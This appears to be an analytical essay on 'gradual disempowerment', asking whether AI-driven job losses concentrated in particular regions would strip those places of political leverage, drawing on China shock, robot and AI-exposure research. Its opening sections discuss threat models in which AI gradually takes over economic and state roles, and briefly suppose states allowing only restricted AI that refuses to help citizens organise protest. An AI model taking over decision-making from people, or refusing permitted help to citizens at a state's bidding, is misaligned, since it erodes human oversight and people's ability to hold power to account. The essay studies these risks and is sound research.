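# Regional Job Loss from AI and the Political Power of Places

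## Why place might matter to gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Six researchers introduced the idea under that name in January 2025, as an alternative to the older scenario in which a powerful AI system quickly seizes control. In the gradual version, firms, officials and voters hand over work and decisions to machines a piece at a time, because the machines do them better or cheaper, until institutions that once depended on people no longer do.

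Job losses concentrated in particular places are one possible route to that outcome. A town may depend on one insurance office or a cluster of call centres for much of its employment. If AI takes over that work, a few places could bear most of the losses and decline, and their residents could lose the means to influence governments and firms. Rapid growth in Chinese imports did something similar to American factory towns from the 1990s, an episode economists call the China shock. AI might or might not have similar effects. Even if it did, it would be unclear whether humans as a whole had lost power or some humans had lost it to others.

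### What keeps institutions working for people

In *Position*, the conference version of the January paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that large social systems behave tolerably because people influence them in two ways. Explicit influence is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed. An economy needs workers and a government needs taxpayers, so a government that neglects its people's health or schooling makes itself poorer and weaker, whether or not it cares about them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, but people could lose the implicit kind without anyone deciding to take it away.

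*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the next steps in the argument. Systems that rely less on human labour and thought will serve human interests less well. AI may take over the important roles, partly because it pursues the aims people give it more ruthlessly than a person would. Problems in one system then spread to others, as when a company that has grown rich from automation pressures the government that should regulate it. None of this requires AI to be deceitful. A board might overrule its AI's strategy, see the share price fall as a result, and stop intervening. The profile expresses great uncertainty about how likely such scenarios are.

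The argument rests mainly on the claim that being needed matters more than having a vote. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the paper, defended this claim in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth, and said that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud would be less afraid of a machine government that still needed people than of a human government that didn't. This is a strong claim about history, and it is hard to test because voting rights and demand for educated workers spread through many of the same countries in the same period. Anyone who gives more credit to voting rights, or to the movements that won them, will find the forecast less alarming.

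Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable and may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure basic needs amid enormous wealth. Relative disempowerment could look like good news for quite a while. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a study of twelve industrialised economies, estimates that labour's share of income in all of them is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. The model assumes competitive markets, and the result is less reassuring if the share falls because firms have gained market power. Still, pay can rise while labour's share falls, which is roughly how relative disempowerment would appear in the national accounts.

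### The rentier-state comparison

Rentier states are the closest existing example of states that can do without their people's work. They live on income from a resource, usually oil, so they have little need to tax their citizens or keep them productive. The worry is that a state living on income from AI would be in the same position.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, tie the comparison to the loss of labour taxes, using a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. Write $\alpha$ for the share of national income that goes to capital, and $\varepsilon$ for the elasticity that governs how the taxable labour base responds. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is then

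$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\varepsilon$ set at 0.5 for illustration, the ceiling is about 46 per cent of GDP when capital takes 40 per cent of income. It falls to 18 per cent when capital takes 80 per cent, and to just under 5 per cent when capital takes 95 per cent. In that last case, the government has to find money elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, which would keep schools funded. It would not by itself make the government depend on workers again, because the revenue would come from AI, which is the danger described in the rentier comparison.

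Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarizes two decades of scholarship that associates oil with autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Duvenaud suggests Saudi Arabia as perhaps the closest existing analogue, pointing to the many relatives of princes there who hold make-work posts and have very little room for politics. They are comfortable, so their disempowerment is relative.

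Norway is a possible counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* cites it as a mineral-rich democracy that puts its oil profits into a sovereign wealth fund, plausibly to the benefit of most citizens. Norway was a democracy before it had oil, so in that respect it is a better guide than Saudi Arabia to what AI revenue might do in an established democracy. But oil never made Norwegian workers unnecessary, because hospitals, shipyards and the army still needed people. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall, but it doesn't show whether a democracy can survive when it no longer needs its citizens' labour.

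### From countries to places

Kulveit and colleagues divide their subject by system: the economy, culture, the state. They do not divide it by place. The regional version is therefore an extension of their argument, and if it fails, theirs may still stand. It goes like this:

1. AI displaces workers.
2. The losses concentrate in particular places.
3. Those places do not recover.
4. Their public budgets come to depend on money from elsewhere.
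5. Their people lose political leverage.

People discussing AI and jobs often confuse exposure, adoption and displacement, which come at the start of this chain. *AI exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, so a highly exposed job may still be safe. *AI adoption* is actual use by people or firms in a place. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of a job that an employer would otherwise have offered, because AI does the work. In an office that handles insurance claims, for example, AI might be able to do 60 per cent of the tasks. The office is exposed whether or not the manager has bought the software. If the manager buys it and the same staff handle more claims, the office has adopted AI but no jobs have been displaced. If the manager keeps everyone but stops recruiting because AI does the work new staff would have done, jobs are displaced without layoffs,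 and the town may take years to notice.

Job losses are concentrated in a place when its share of a country's losses is larger than its share of the country's jobs. A county with 1 per cent of the jobs has a concentrated loss if it suffers 5 per cent of the losses, but not if it suffers 1 per cent, however painful those losses are. If new employers then fail to arrive, the local tax base shrinks and *transfer dependence* rises. Transfer dependence is the share of a place's income or public budget that comes from higher levels of government.

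The rentier comparison needs some adjustment, because an oil state owns its oil, whereas a declining region depends on transfers from the national government. As a result, local officials might rely less on local taxpayers, and the national government might rely less on the region. Studies of local governments that depend on grants can test at least the first possibility.

*Political leverage*, finally, is the ability of the people of a place to obtain decisions they want, through votes or by withholding something others need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should handle advanced AI, uses the word in the second sense. It says workers have leverage because they can withhold their labour, and it looks for an arrangement that would give people comparable leverage over an automated economy. Someone who loses a job immediately loses the ability to strike but can still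 vote. A poor place therefore becomes powerless only if votes from such places stop producing results, or if those votes only ever produced results because they were backed by some other form of leverage.

A chain of five steps like this is less likely to hold than it seems when read in order. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time. But the same outcome could also come about without the middle steps. If job losses were spread evenly across a country, there would be no divide between winning and losing regions, and workers could lose more leverage than they would from concentrated losses, because no thriving region would remain where employers still needed workers.

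### When a region's loss is a human loss

Suppose the whole chain holds for a county in Ohio, and its income and influence end up in California. Power has then passed from one group of humans to another, as it often has before. Duvenaud's own example is the English aristocracy, who had land and political connections when industry arrived but mostly missed out on the new wealth, which went to other humans.

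Attempts to quantify human control have the same problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, scores effective human agency from 0 to 1, and notes that the score does not specify how influence is distributed among people. A county could therefore lose all its influence without changing the score.

Regional decline counts towards human disempowerment, then, only if it has some further effect, and it might weaken resistance to handing more over to AI. The people who lose most from AI have the most reason to resist, but if they live in places that no government or firm needs to please, people in the places that profit will make the decisions.

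Job loss might also spread from place to place, perhaps from a town that depends on call centres to a city that depends on accountancy, leaving fewer and fewer people whose work is needed. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible end point in which an elite controls very capable AI, and law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes still formally exist but have little effect. Some critics of the gradual argument think the process would stop at roughly this point, because owners who want to keep power will keep it as long as their AI systems do what they ask. On that view, the danger is extreme inequality among humans. Most people might notice little difference between this and full disempowerment, although the members of a human elite could still disagree with each other, change their minds or die.

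A region's loss of influence might also matter because it could be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two requirements for the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans: the loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic means to restore it. Regional losses accumulate only if the early ones persist until later ones arrive, so a region that declines for twenty years and then revives adds nothing to the total. Permanence alone is the weakest of these grounds, because one region can stay subordinate to another for centuries even when humans run everything.

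### Whether people would let it happen

All of this assumes that people do not stop the process. Jedlička (2026) considers this assumption bad sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. The objection is that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse and treat citizens as onlookers. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

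Jedlička also doubts that AI will arrive everywhere in the same way. The European Union has strong worker protections and social insurance, China has a party that can control deployment directly, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička thinks different speeds and outcomes are more likely than a single disempowerment that is "global and permanent".

The machine-breakers are weak evidence for this case, because Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Their example makes it probable that people will resist, but not that resistance will work. Jedlička also concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

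Uneven arrival is a weak objection to the regional version in particular, because it is what would concentrate the losses. It may even sharpen the conflict Jedlička expects between a bloc whose livelihoods depend on AI and the people AI has displaced, since that conflict becomes regional if the two groups live in different parts of the country. But uneven arrival also leaves some places with their jobs and institutions intact, and effective resistance could start there.

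The best available reply to the critique is Duvenaud's, from an interview published months earlier. Duvenaud expects people to resist. Politicians will compete to protect jobs from AI and voters will back them, but the policies will disappoint every time because governments will have no workable way to slow automation. People living on a basic income might become something like full-time activists, since lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead, and governments would come under pressure to shut them out. Seeing the danger would not be enough to prevent it, just as Europeans saw the First World War coming and failed to coordinate against it. A state might also allow the public only restricted AI systems that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

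The disagreement is more about whether people will have leverage than about whether they will object. Duvenaud is pessimistic because he expects competition to leave behind anyone who keeps humans in the loop. That pressure should be strongest in work that one place sells to another, such as software or claims processing, and weaker in a local school or court, whose users cannot easily go elsewhere. The screenwriters' strike fits both accounts, since people did resist, and they had some leverage because studios still needed writers. If a town's main employer has already replaced its staff, those workers cannot gain the same leverage by striking.

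## How factory job losses became lasting local decline

Economists have studied American factory towns most closely to learn how places cope with concentrated job losses. The China shock is a useful case because its cause lay outside the United States, it hit some towns far harder than others, and it peaked long enough ago for researchers to see what followed. Most economists had expected little local damage because they assumed that workers move freely between industries and regions. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) illustrates this earlier view with the closure of a furniture factory around Hickory, North Carolina. Under that view, the closure should hurt the factory's former workers no more than it hurts equally skilled service workers in Houston or Miami, because all of them compete for the same jobs.

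### Measuring a shock that starts abroad

No statistical office records how hard imports hit a town. A chair made in China goes to shops all over the country, while the damage falls wherever Americans used to make chairs. Economists therefore use a *shift-share measure*, which allocates national import growth to places according to what they were already producing. For a place $r$, exposure is

$$E_r=\sum_j \frac{L_{rj}}{L_r}\times\frac{\Delta M_j}{L_j}$$

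Here $L_{rj}$ is the number of local jobs in industry $j$ and $L_r$ is the total number of local jobs, so the first fraction is the industry's share of local employment. $\Delta M_j$ is the growth in national imports of that industry's goods and $L_j$ is the industry's national workforce, so the second fraction, the "shift", is import growth per worker in the industry.

If furniture imports rise by $20,000 for every furniture worker in the country, a town with 20 per cent of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of $4,000 per worker, and a town with 2 per cent has $400. If the first town also makes toys, its toy exposure is added to the $4,000. Like AI exposure, the number measures pressure on jobs rather than actual job losses.

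In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) calculated exposure to Chinese imports for the 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States. A commuting zone is a group of counties within which most people both live and work. In the median zone, Chinese imports grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s and by $2,110 between 2000 and 2007, both scaled to ten years. The amount of manufacturing in a zone explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure, and what the factories made mattered much more. Among large zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the least.

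If Americans suddenly want more phones, phone imports and American phone-making jobs may both rise, making the imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, and from the zone's mix of industries ten years earlier. Growth that appears in all those markets probably comes from changes inside China, such as its market reforms and its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. With this correction, each additional $1,000 of imports per worker was associated with a fall of 0.60 percentage points in the share of working-age people who had factory jobs, compared with 0.17 points without it.

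Autor and colleagues also checked whether the zones later hit by Chinese competition had already been losing factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, and found little sign of it. This suggests the losses weren't just an older trend continuing, but it doesn't rule out a cause that reached every rich country at once in the 1990s. For example, automation might have weakened the same industries everywhere and let Chinese firms in. The researchers say they cannot categorically reject this, although productivity was growing about twice as fast in Chinese factories as in American ones.

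### What each $1,000 of imports did

In the furniture town above, the estimate implies a loss of about 2.4 percentage points over a decade. If the town has 50,000 people of working age, that is roughly 1,200 factory jobs. The other town would lose about 120.

Other local employers did not make up for the lost factory jobs. For each $1,000 of exposure, employment outside manufacturing fell by 0.18 points, too little to distinguish from no change, and the share of working-age people with any job fell by 0.77 points. Less than a third of that 0.77-point fall appeared as unemployment, and the rest, 0.55 points, was people who had stopped looking for work. The employment rate fell by 1.11 points among people who had never attended college and by 0.42 points among those who had.

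The national total of jobs lost is less certain. *The China Syndrome* attributes about a fifth of the fall in the manufacturing share of employment between 1990 and 2007, or about 1.5 million factory jobs, to the part of import growth that came from changes in China. Counting all import growth would roughly double the share. MIT's *Q&A*, an interview with David Autor, puts the loss by 2011 at 1 million factory jobs and 2.4 million jobs of all kinds.

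Even the highest of these figures is small for the United States as a whole. *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, notes that layoffs and closures end roughly 30 million American jobs every year, and that most of the workers who lose them move on to growing firms. When the losses are large relative to the local economy, too few nearby firms are growing. Local spending also falls, and the central bank can do little about it because it sets one interest rate for the whole country.

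The concentrated shock of Chinese imports did the most harm where no comparable gain offset it. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer factory jobs than the United States or Britain because they sold much more to China in return. In Japan, districts whose industries faced rising Chinese imports gained jobs, as local firms bought cheap Chinese parts and exported more.

Industrial robots are a closer analogy for AI than imports are. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the same kind of measure to American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, using the growth of robots in each industry instead of imports. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate by about 0.4 percentage points and its wages by about 0.8 per cent, compared with other zones. For the country as a whole the effects were about half as large, because cheaper goods benefit buyers elsewhere.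 Carmakers installed more robots than any other industry, so areas with car plants were among the most exposed. However, robots replaced a narrow range of manual tasks, and the United States added only about one per thousand workers in this period, so the study covers only a small part of what automation can do.

One finding in *The China Syndrome* may also bear on office work. Commuting zones that started with more routine jobs, a category that includes accountants and secretaries as well as machine operators, lost more factory employment regardless of their exposure to Chinese imports. This finding doesn't directly show what happened to the office workers.

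### From the factory gate outwards

Much of the job loss came through plant closures, which eliminate all of a plant's jobs at once. Suppliers, hauliers and lunch counters then lose the plant's business, and laid-off workers spend less while competing for the remaining jobs. The wage figures are consistent with this. Weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 per cent for each $1,000 of exposure, while average factory wages did not change measurably, perhaps because the most productive workers kept their jobs. People without any college education lost almost as many jobs outside the factories as inside them.

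House prices fall next, because demand drops while the houses remain for decades after the employer has gone. Lower prices reduce what owners could raise by selling up, make the town a cheap place to live for people on pensions or benefits, and shrink the local tax base.

Young people react fastest. In more exposed zones, the population aged 18 to 24 shrank for five or six years after China joined the World Trade Organization, though it recovered by 2010. From 2000 to 2019, Autor and colleagues found, the only American-born residents who left in measurable numbers were those aged 25 to 39. People of this age are the most likely to start families and firms, so their departure hurts a town more than losing the same number of other residents would.

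Many older workers left the labour force. About one in ten of the people who lost work because of imports went onto federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme created for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Government transfers fell far short of replacing the lost pay. For each $1,000 of import exposure, transfers rose by $58 per resident, while household earnings fell by $549 per working-age adult.

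Youngstown, Ohio, went through all of this a generation before the China shock. On 19 September 1977, Youngstown Sheet and Tube, owned by a New Orleans shipping conglomerate, announced that it would close most of its Campbell Works, eliminating about 5,000 jobs. Other steelmakers closed their mills in the valley over the next few years, and estimates of the total loss, including suppliers, range from 40,000 to 50,000 jobs. Local clergy and steelworkers formed a coalition to buy the Campbell Works and run it themselves, but in 1979 the federal government refused the loan guarantees they needed. The city's population fell from about 140,000 in 1970 to about 60,000 in 2020.

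That last figure overstates the population loss across Youngstown's local labour market. The surrounding county lost only about a quarter of its people over the same fifty years, because many families who left the city moved to its suburbs. Still, people did eventually leave, as they did from many cities in the Midwest and Northeast whose industries declined after 1960. In those cities, the large population losses often came decades after the jobs began to disappear.

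### Why people stayed

*The China Syndrome* found no reliable effect of import competition on local population, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Economists had expected people to leave sooner, and had expected this migration to spread the local shock across the country and bring wages and employment back into line.

To see who was moving, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individuals through Census Bureau data that link workers to employers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. They found that people who worked in 2000 in a zone with exposure one standard deviation above the average became less likely to take a job in another zone. The number who did so was lower by about 0.3 per cent of the zone's original working-age population. Arrivals of workers from other zones fell by twice as much. Migration therefore did reduce the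 number of workers in exposed zones, but only because fewer people came.

White workers became less likely to leave, while Black, Hispanic and other workers, taken together, became more likely to leave. The general claim that people in declining places won't move is therefore partly a claim about white workers.

People may have stayed for several reasons. Moving costs money, and people who have just lost a job have little of it. They would also leave behind parents, grandparents and friends who provide childcare and company. Benefits go further where housing is cheap. Someone who did want to leave a furniture town might also find that the obvious destinations were losing jobs too, because they had similar industries. Autor and colleagues cannot tell which of these reasons mattered most. The last is particularly relevant to AI, because a technology that affects the same occupation in every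 city at once would leave fewer places worth moving to.

Britain's coalfields show how unemployment figures can miss job losses when people neither leave nor find work. The state coal industry employed more than 200,000 people at the start of the miners' strike of 1984, and fewer than one in ten of those jobs remained when the government privatised the industry ten years later. Beatty and Fothergill (1996), in *Labour market adjustment in areas of chronic industrial decline*, examined where the men had gone. Some commuted further or moved away, but the largest group left the labour force, many of them onto sickness benefits. Recorded unemployment therefore hardly rose, and it gave people in London little sign of the damage.

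By 2004, new jobs in the coalfields had replaced about 60 per cent of the men's jobs lost from mining since the early 1980s (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, *Twenty years on*, 2007). Yet in 2014, thirty years after the strike began, the coalfields still had only 50 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 67 nationally (Foden, Fothergill and Gore, *The State of the Coalfields*). Part of that gap exists because residents commute to nearby cities. Employment rates in American coal counties were also still low more than a quarter of a century after the industry's downturn began in 1980.

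### What had recovered by 2019

The China shock stopped growing around 2010, but Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that its effects had not faded over the following decade. Between 2000 and 2019, import competition lowered the share of Americans working in factories by about 1.5 percentage points, and 86 per cent of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate. Places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst. Employers in growing industries want graduates, and a town built around one trade loses its suppliers and skilled workforce when it loses that trade.

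The 2025 study, by the same three lead authors, considerably complicates this account. The table gives its results for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, and the last uses the population at the time.

| Change since 2000, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
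| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age residents with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Factory employment kept falling for the whole period, but other jobs grew so fast after 2010 that total employment ended up growing more in exposed places than in the rest of the country. The employment rate stayed about a percentage point lower because the population grew too. That gap is no longer statistically significant by 2019, so the evidence here is weaker for lasting joblessness than in the 2021 study, but stronger for a recovery in the number of jobs.

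The new jobs mostly went to different people. Workers moving into other kinds of work in the same zone accounted for less than 15 per cent of the fall in factory employment. Most of the growth came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from adults, many of them immigrants, who had not held a recorded American job before. Women, graduates, American-born Hispanics and Asian immigrants gained the most. White and Black Americans without degrees bore nearly all the net losses.

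The jobs also paid less. Over 60 per cent of the net gain was in the bottom third of the earnings distribution and 6 per cent in the top third. More than half of the gross growth was in health and education, followed by shops and restaurants. Autor and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that pensions sustain this economy. In their account, former factory workers stay in the area as they age, and Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older Americans, pay for the clinics that treat them. Younger arrivals staff the clinics and bring children, who need teachers.

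If that is right, the place has recovered but also become more dependent. A furniture town used to support itself by selling furniture to the rest of the country, and its workers could interrupt the supply. A hospital that depends on Medicare is essential to the people around it, but a strike there would affect hardly anyone in other states.

Some places did much better. Pittsburgh, little more than an hour's drive from Youngstown, lost its steel jobs in the same years but rebuilt its economy around healthcare, robotics and software. It already had research universities and a hospital system far larger than Youngstown's. The recovery took decades, and the city today has fewer than half the residents it had in 1950, so many of the steelworkers' families were no longer there to benefit. San Jose was among the zones most exposed to Chinese imports because it made computer hardware, yet its high-wage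 employment grew so strongly that Autor and colleagues left it out of the 2025 analysis as an outlier.

Neither city is typical. Philadelphia, which also has major universities, floundered after its factories closed. Across American metropolitan areas, growth in healthcare has fallen far short of offsetting the drop in employment rates that followed the loss of factory work after 1980.

### Which workers recovered

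In *Trade Adjustment*, the same economists (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2013) used individual earnings records to compare people who worked in 1991 in industries that later faced heavy Chinese competition with people who worked in other industries that year. By 2007, those who had started in the exposed industries had earned less in total and were more likely to have left the labour force and to be receiving disability benefits.

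Losses varied widely around the average, depending on pay. According to EIG's summary, low-paid workers in the exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their starting pay over sixteen years. Middle earners lost much less, and the best-paid third lost practically nothing. Better-paid workers tended to leave a struggling firm early and find a comparable job, while low-paid workers more often stayed until the mass layoff and then ended up in worse jobs or out of work.

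*Places versus people* found a similar gradient using different records. Factory workers in exposed zones who started in the top third of earners lost ground for a decade, then regained nearly all of it. Those who started in the middle became less likely ever to reach the top third, even if they kept working in a local factory. This loss is easy to miss when the worker still has a factory job.

*Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (Yagan, 2019) shows that a recession, like trade, can do lasting harm to workers in the places it hits hardest. Yagan used tax records to compare workers from places that the 2007–2009 recession had hit more or less severely. For each additional percentage point that local unemployment had risen, workers were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to be employed in 2015, even though unemployment had returned to normal by then. Older and lower-paid workers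 again did worst. Moving away did little to restore workers' incomes.

The best-paid third of factory workers recovered because other employers still wanted their skills. The better recovery of higher-paid workers is the best argument, which EIG makes, for expecting AI to do less lasting damage if it mainly displaces well-paid graduates. However, an accountant who loses a job to AI will recover in the same way only if other employers still need accountants or an accountant's other skills.

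### How far to trust the numbers

Almost everything above rests on shift-share comparisons, and econometricians have spent a decade arguing about what those can establish. Such a comparison can be valid if China's gains in each industry were unrelated to other changes in that industry in the United States, or if each town's mix of industries was unrelated to other changes about to affect the town. The second condition is hard to believe of places that differ in schooling, unions and climate. Autor and colleagues rely on the first. They point out that the timing and size of the import surge varied widely between industries, and that the data have mostly passed checks against earlier trends. This evidence will not satisfy critics who think automation hit the same industries in the same years.

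Researchers also dispute how precise these estimates are. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart prosper and decline together for many reasons, but the usual statistical methods count them as independent evidence. *Shift-Share Designs* (Adão, Kolesár and Morales, 2019) tested those methods by inventing random industry shocks and checking whether they appeared to affect real commuting zones. Because the shocks were invented, the tests should have found a significant effect about 5 per cent of the time, but they found one in up to 55 per cent of trials. When the economists applied a corrected method to the China shock, the margins of error widened but the main effects on employment remained.

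The comparisons also cannot give a national total. In the example of the two furniture towns, the method supports a gap of about 1,100 jobs, but it does not establish that one town lost 1,200 and the other 120. If trade with China had also created 500 jobs in each town, the gap would be the same. The national job totals given earlier depend on additional assumptions and deserve less confidence than the local contrasts. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that readers have widely misunderstood the research on this point, partly because of questionable claims in the papers themselves.

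This objection does not rule out local decline. Autor and colleagues accept that the United States as a whole gained from trade with China, but they calculate that average real income fell outright in a substantial number of commuting zones, even with a generous allowance for cheaper goods. In any case, the gap between towns is the relevant measure for a claim about the relative power of places.

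In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) raise a challenge about where the jobs went. Using Census records of workplaces, they found that exposure to Chinese imports moved employment from manufacturing into services, and that much of this shift happened inside firms. Companies cut back production while hiring designers, managers and wholesale staff. The gains in service jobs were large on the West Coast and in big cities with many graduates. Few service jobs appeared in much of the Midwest and South, where fewer people had degrees and more worked in factories. Bloom and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about half of the gap in job growth between the two groups of regions from 1997 to 2007.

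Their results can be reconciled with those in *Places versus people*, because a firm can replace its factory jobs with office jobs without offering the new jobs to its factory workers. In the 2025 data, few of those workers moved into office jobs, either locally or elsewhere. Both income and influence probably moved with the jobs, from Hickory towards places like San Jose. But the expanding part of each firm still had to hire people, which is a reason to treat the China shock as good evidence about what happens to places but much weaker evidence about a technology that might also do the designers' work.

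## Where the jobs exposed to AI are

Chinese imports did lasting damage to some American towns because the industries they hit were concentrated in a few places. AI would do the same only if the jobs it displaces are also concentrated. Nobody can know in advance where those jobs are, so economists map the jobs exposed to AI instead. Most of their maps rank San Jose, Seattle and Washington among the most exposed places and factory towns among the least. Economists disagree more about how far the most exposed places stand above the rest, and they draw very different conclusions about how much harm to expect there.

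### Building an exposure map

Many of the maps start from the occupation scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. The team took the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation in its O\*NET database. Human reviewers and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that meet this standard.

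The mapmaker then weights the scores by local employment. For a place $r$, exposure is

$$A_r=\sum_o \frac{L_{ro}}{L_r}\times s_o$$

where $L_{ro}$ is the number of local jobs in occupation $o$, $L_r$ is the total number of local jobs and $s_o$ is the occupation's score. The formula has the same form as the import measure, with occupations in place of industries and task scores in place of import growth.

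*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, a March 2026 study from Digital Planet at Tufts University, calculates the AI exposure of Abilene, Texas, as an example. It multiplies each occupation's score, a blend of three sets of scores, by the number of workers in that occupation. Chief executives score 0.63 and Abilene has 50 of them, which adds 31.5 to the total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by the 63,940 workers covered gives Abilene an exposure of 0.50.

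The task scores depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise with three newer models and the same rubric, in which average exposure diverged 3.6-fold. The choice of rater could also change how places rank, because the raters disagreed more about some jobs than others, most of all about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Scores built by different research teams correlate weakly with one another, and some correlate negatively.

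A more reassuring check is whether experienced workers would accept a model's output. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, compared such judgements with an established set of AI exposure scores across 22 job families and found almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.91. The main exception was legal work, which ranked second on exposure but tenth on accepted work because reviewers rejected about half of the models' output.

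Averaging the exposure scores of an occupation's tasks assumes that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. A good receptionist also knows which callers are anxious and which manager will ring back, and no task list includes that. The content of jobs also changes, which a score fixed in 2023 doesn't capture. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, found that average exposure in advertised work had fallen, mostly in the occupations that were most exposed at the start.

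The last step gives an occupation the same score everywhere. A bookkeeper at a Manhattan bank counts the same as one at a feed store in rural Alabama, although the bank will probably buy the software first. The maps therefore show only differences in the mix of jobs, and the eventual losses may vary more from place to place than the maps suggest. Maps with large units also hide the differences within each unit. Within Beijing, for example, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found high exposure in a triangle of knowledge-intensive districts and low exposure across much of the city's edge.

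### Which places rank highest

In *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* (February 2025), the research institution Brookings mapped the Eloundou scores by county and metropolitan area. It estimated that AI could affect at least half the tasks of 43 per cent of workers in San Jose and 31 per cent in Las Vegas. The share was also low in Toledo and Fort Wayne, two Midwestern manufacturing cities. It averaged 35 per cent in highly urban counties and 30 per cent in rural ones. The range within California was wider, from 42.8 per cent in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, to 26.7 per cent in Mono County, in the mountains.

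Earlier Brookings maps of automation showed nearly the opposite pattern. Industrial machinery and older software replaced routine work, much of it in small towns in the South and the industrial Midwest. The places those technologies hit hardest now look among the least exposed to AI, though Brookings adds that they may also miss the largest gains.

A newer map based on different data shows a similar ranking. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, scored 386 metropolitan areas using job advertisements from the year to May 2026. The scores build on its *AI at Work Report 2025* (2025), which used AI models to rate almost 2,900 workplace skills by how far generative AI could transform their use. A metropolitan area's score is roughly the percentage of skills in a typical local advertisement that AI could largely or fully transform. San Jose scores 59, Seattle 57, Washington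 54, San Francisco 53 and Austin 52, compared with an average of 44. The lowest scores, around 40, are in places such as Gadsden, Alabama, and Williamsport, Pennsylvania, where factories, shops and hospitals do much of the hiring.

Two less famous places are also in Indeed's top ten. Lexington Park, Maryland, has a naval air station that tests new military technology, and Huntsville, Alabama, builds rockets. Both depend heavily on one kind of employer, so they resemble the old factory towns more than San Francisco does. Indeed bases its weights on job advertisements, however, so if employers have already stopped advertising jobs that AI can do, a place can look less exposed because AI has begun to affect it.

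Technology work is also only a small part of the work AI can do. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), an MIT study, measures the wage value of the skills AI can perform. In computing and technology, where adoption is most visible, those skills account for 2.2 per cent of American wages, or about $211 billion. Including administrative, financial and professional work, which exists in every state, brings the figure to 11.7 per cent, or about $1.2 trillion.

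### Two readings of the same places

In June 2026, EIG used the Eloundou scores to compare AI exposure with the China shock. It estimated that 82 per cent of American workers in the 1990s and 2000s were in industries with no measured exposure to Chinese imports. About 5 per cent, or 6 million people, were in industries where these imports grew by at least 15 percentage points relative to output. In footwear, they grew by 77 points. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next forty had 3.2 times. For AI, the ten most exposed zones have only about 1.2 times the average.

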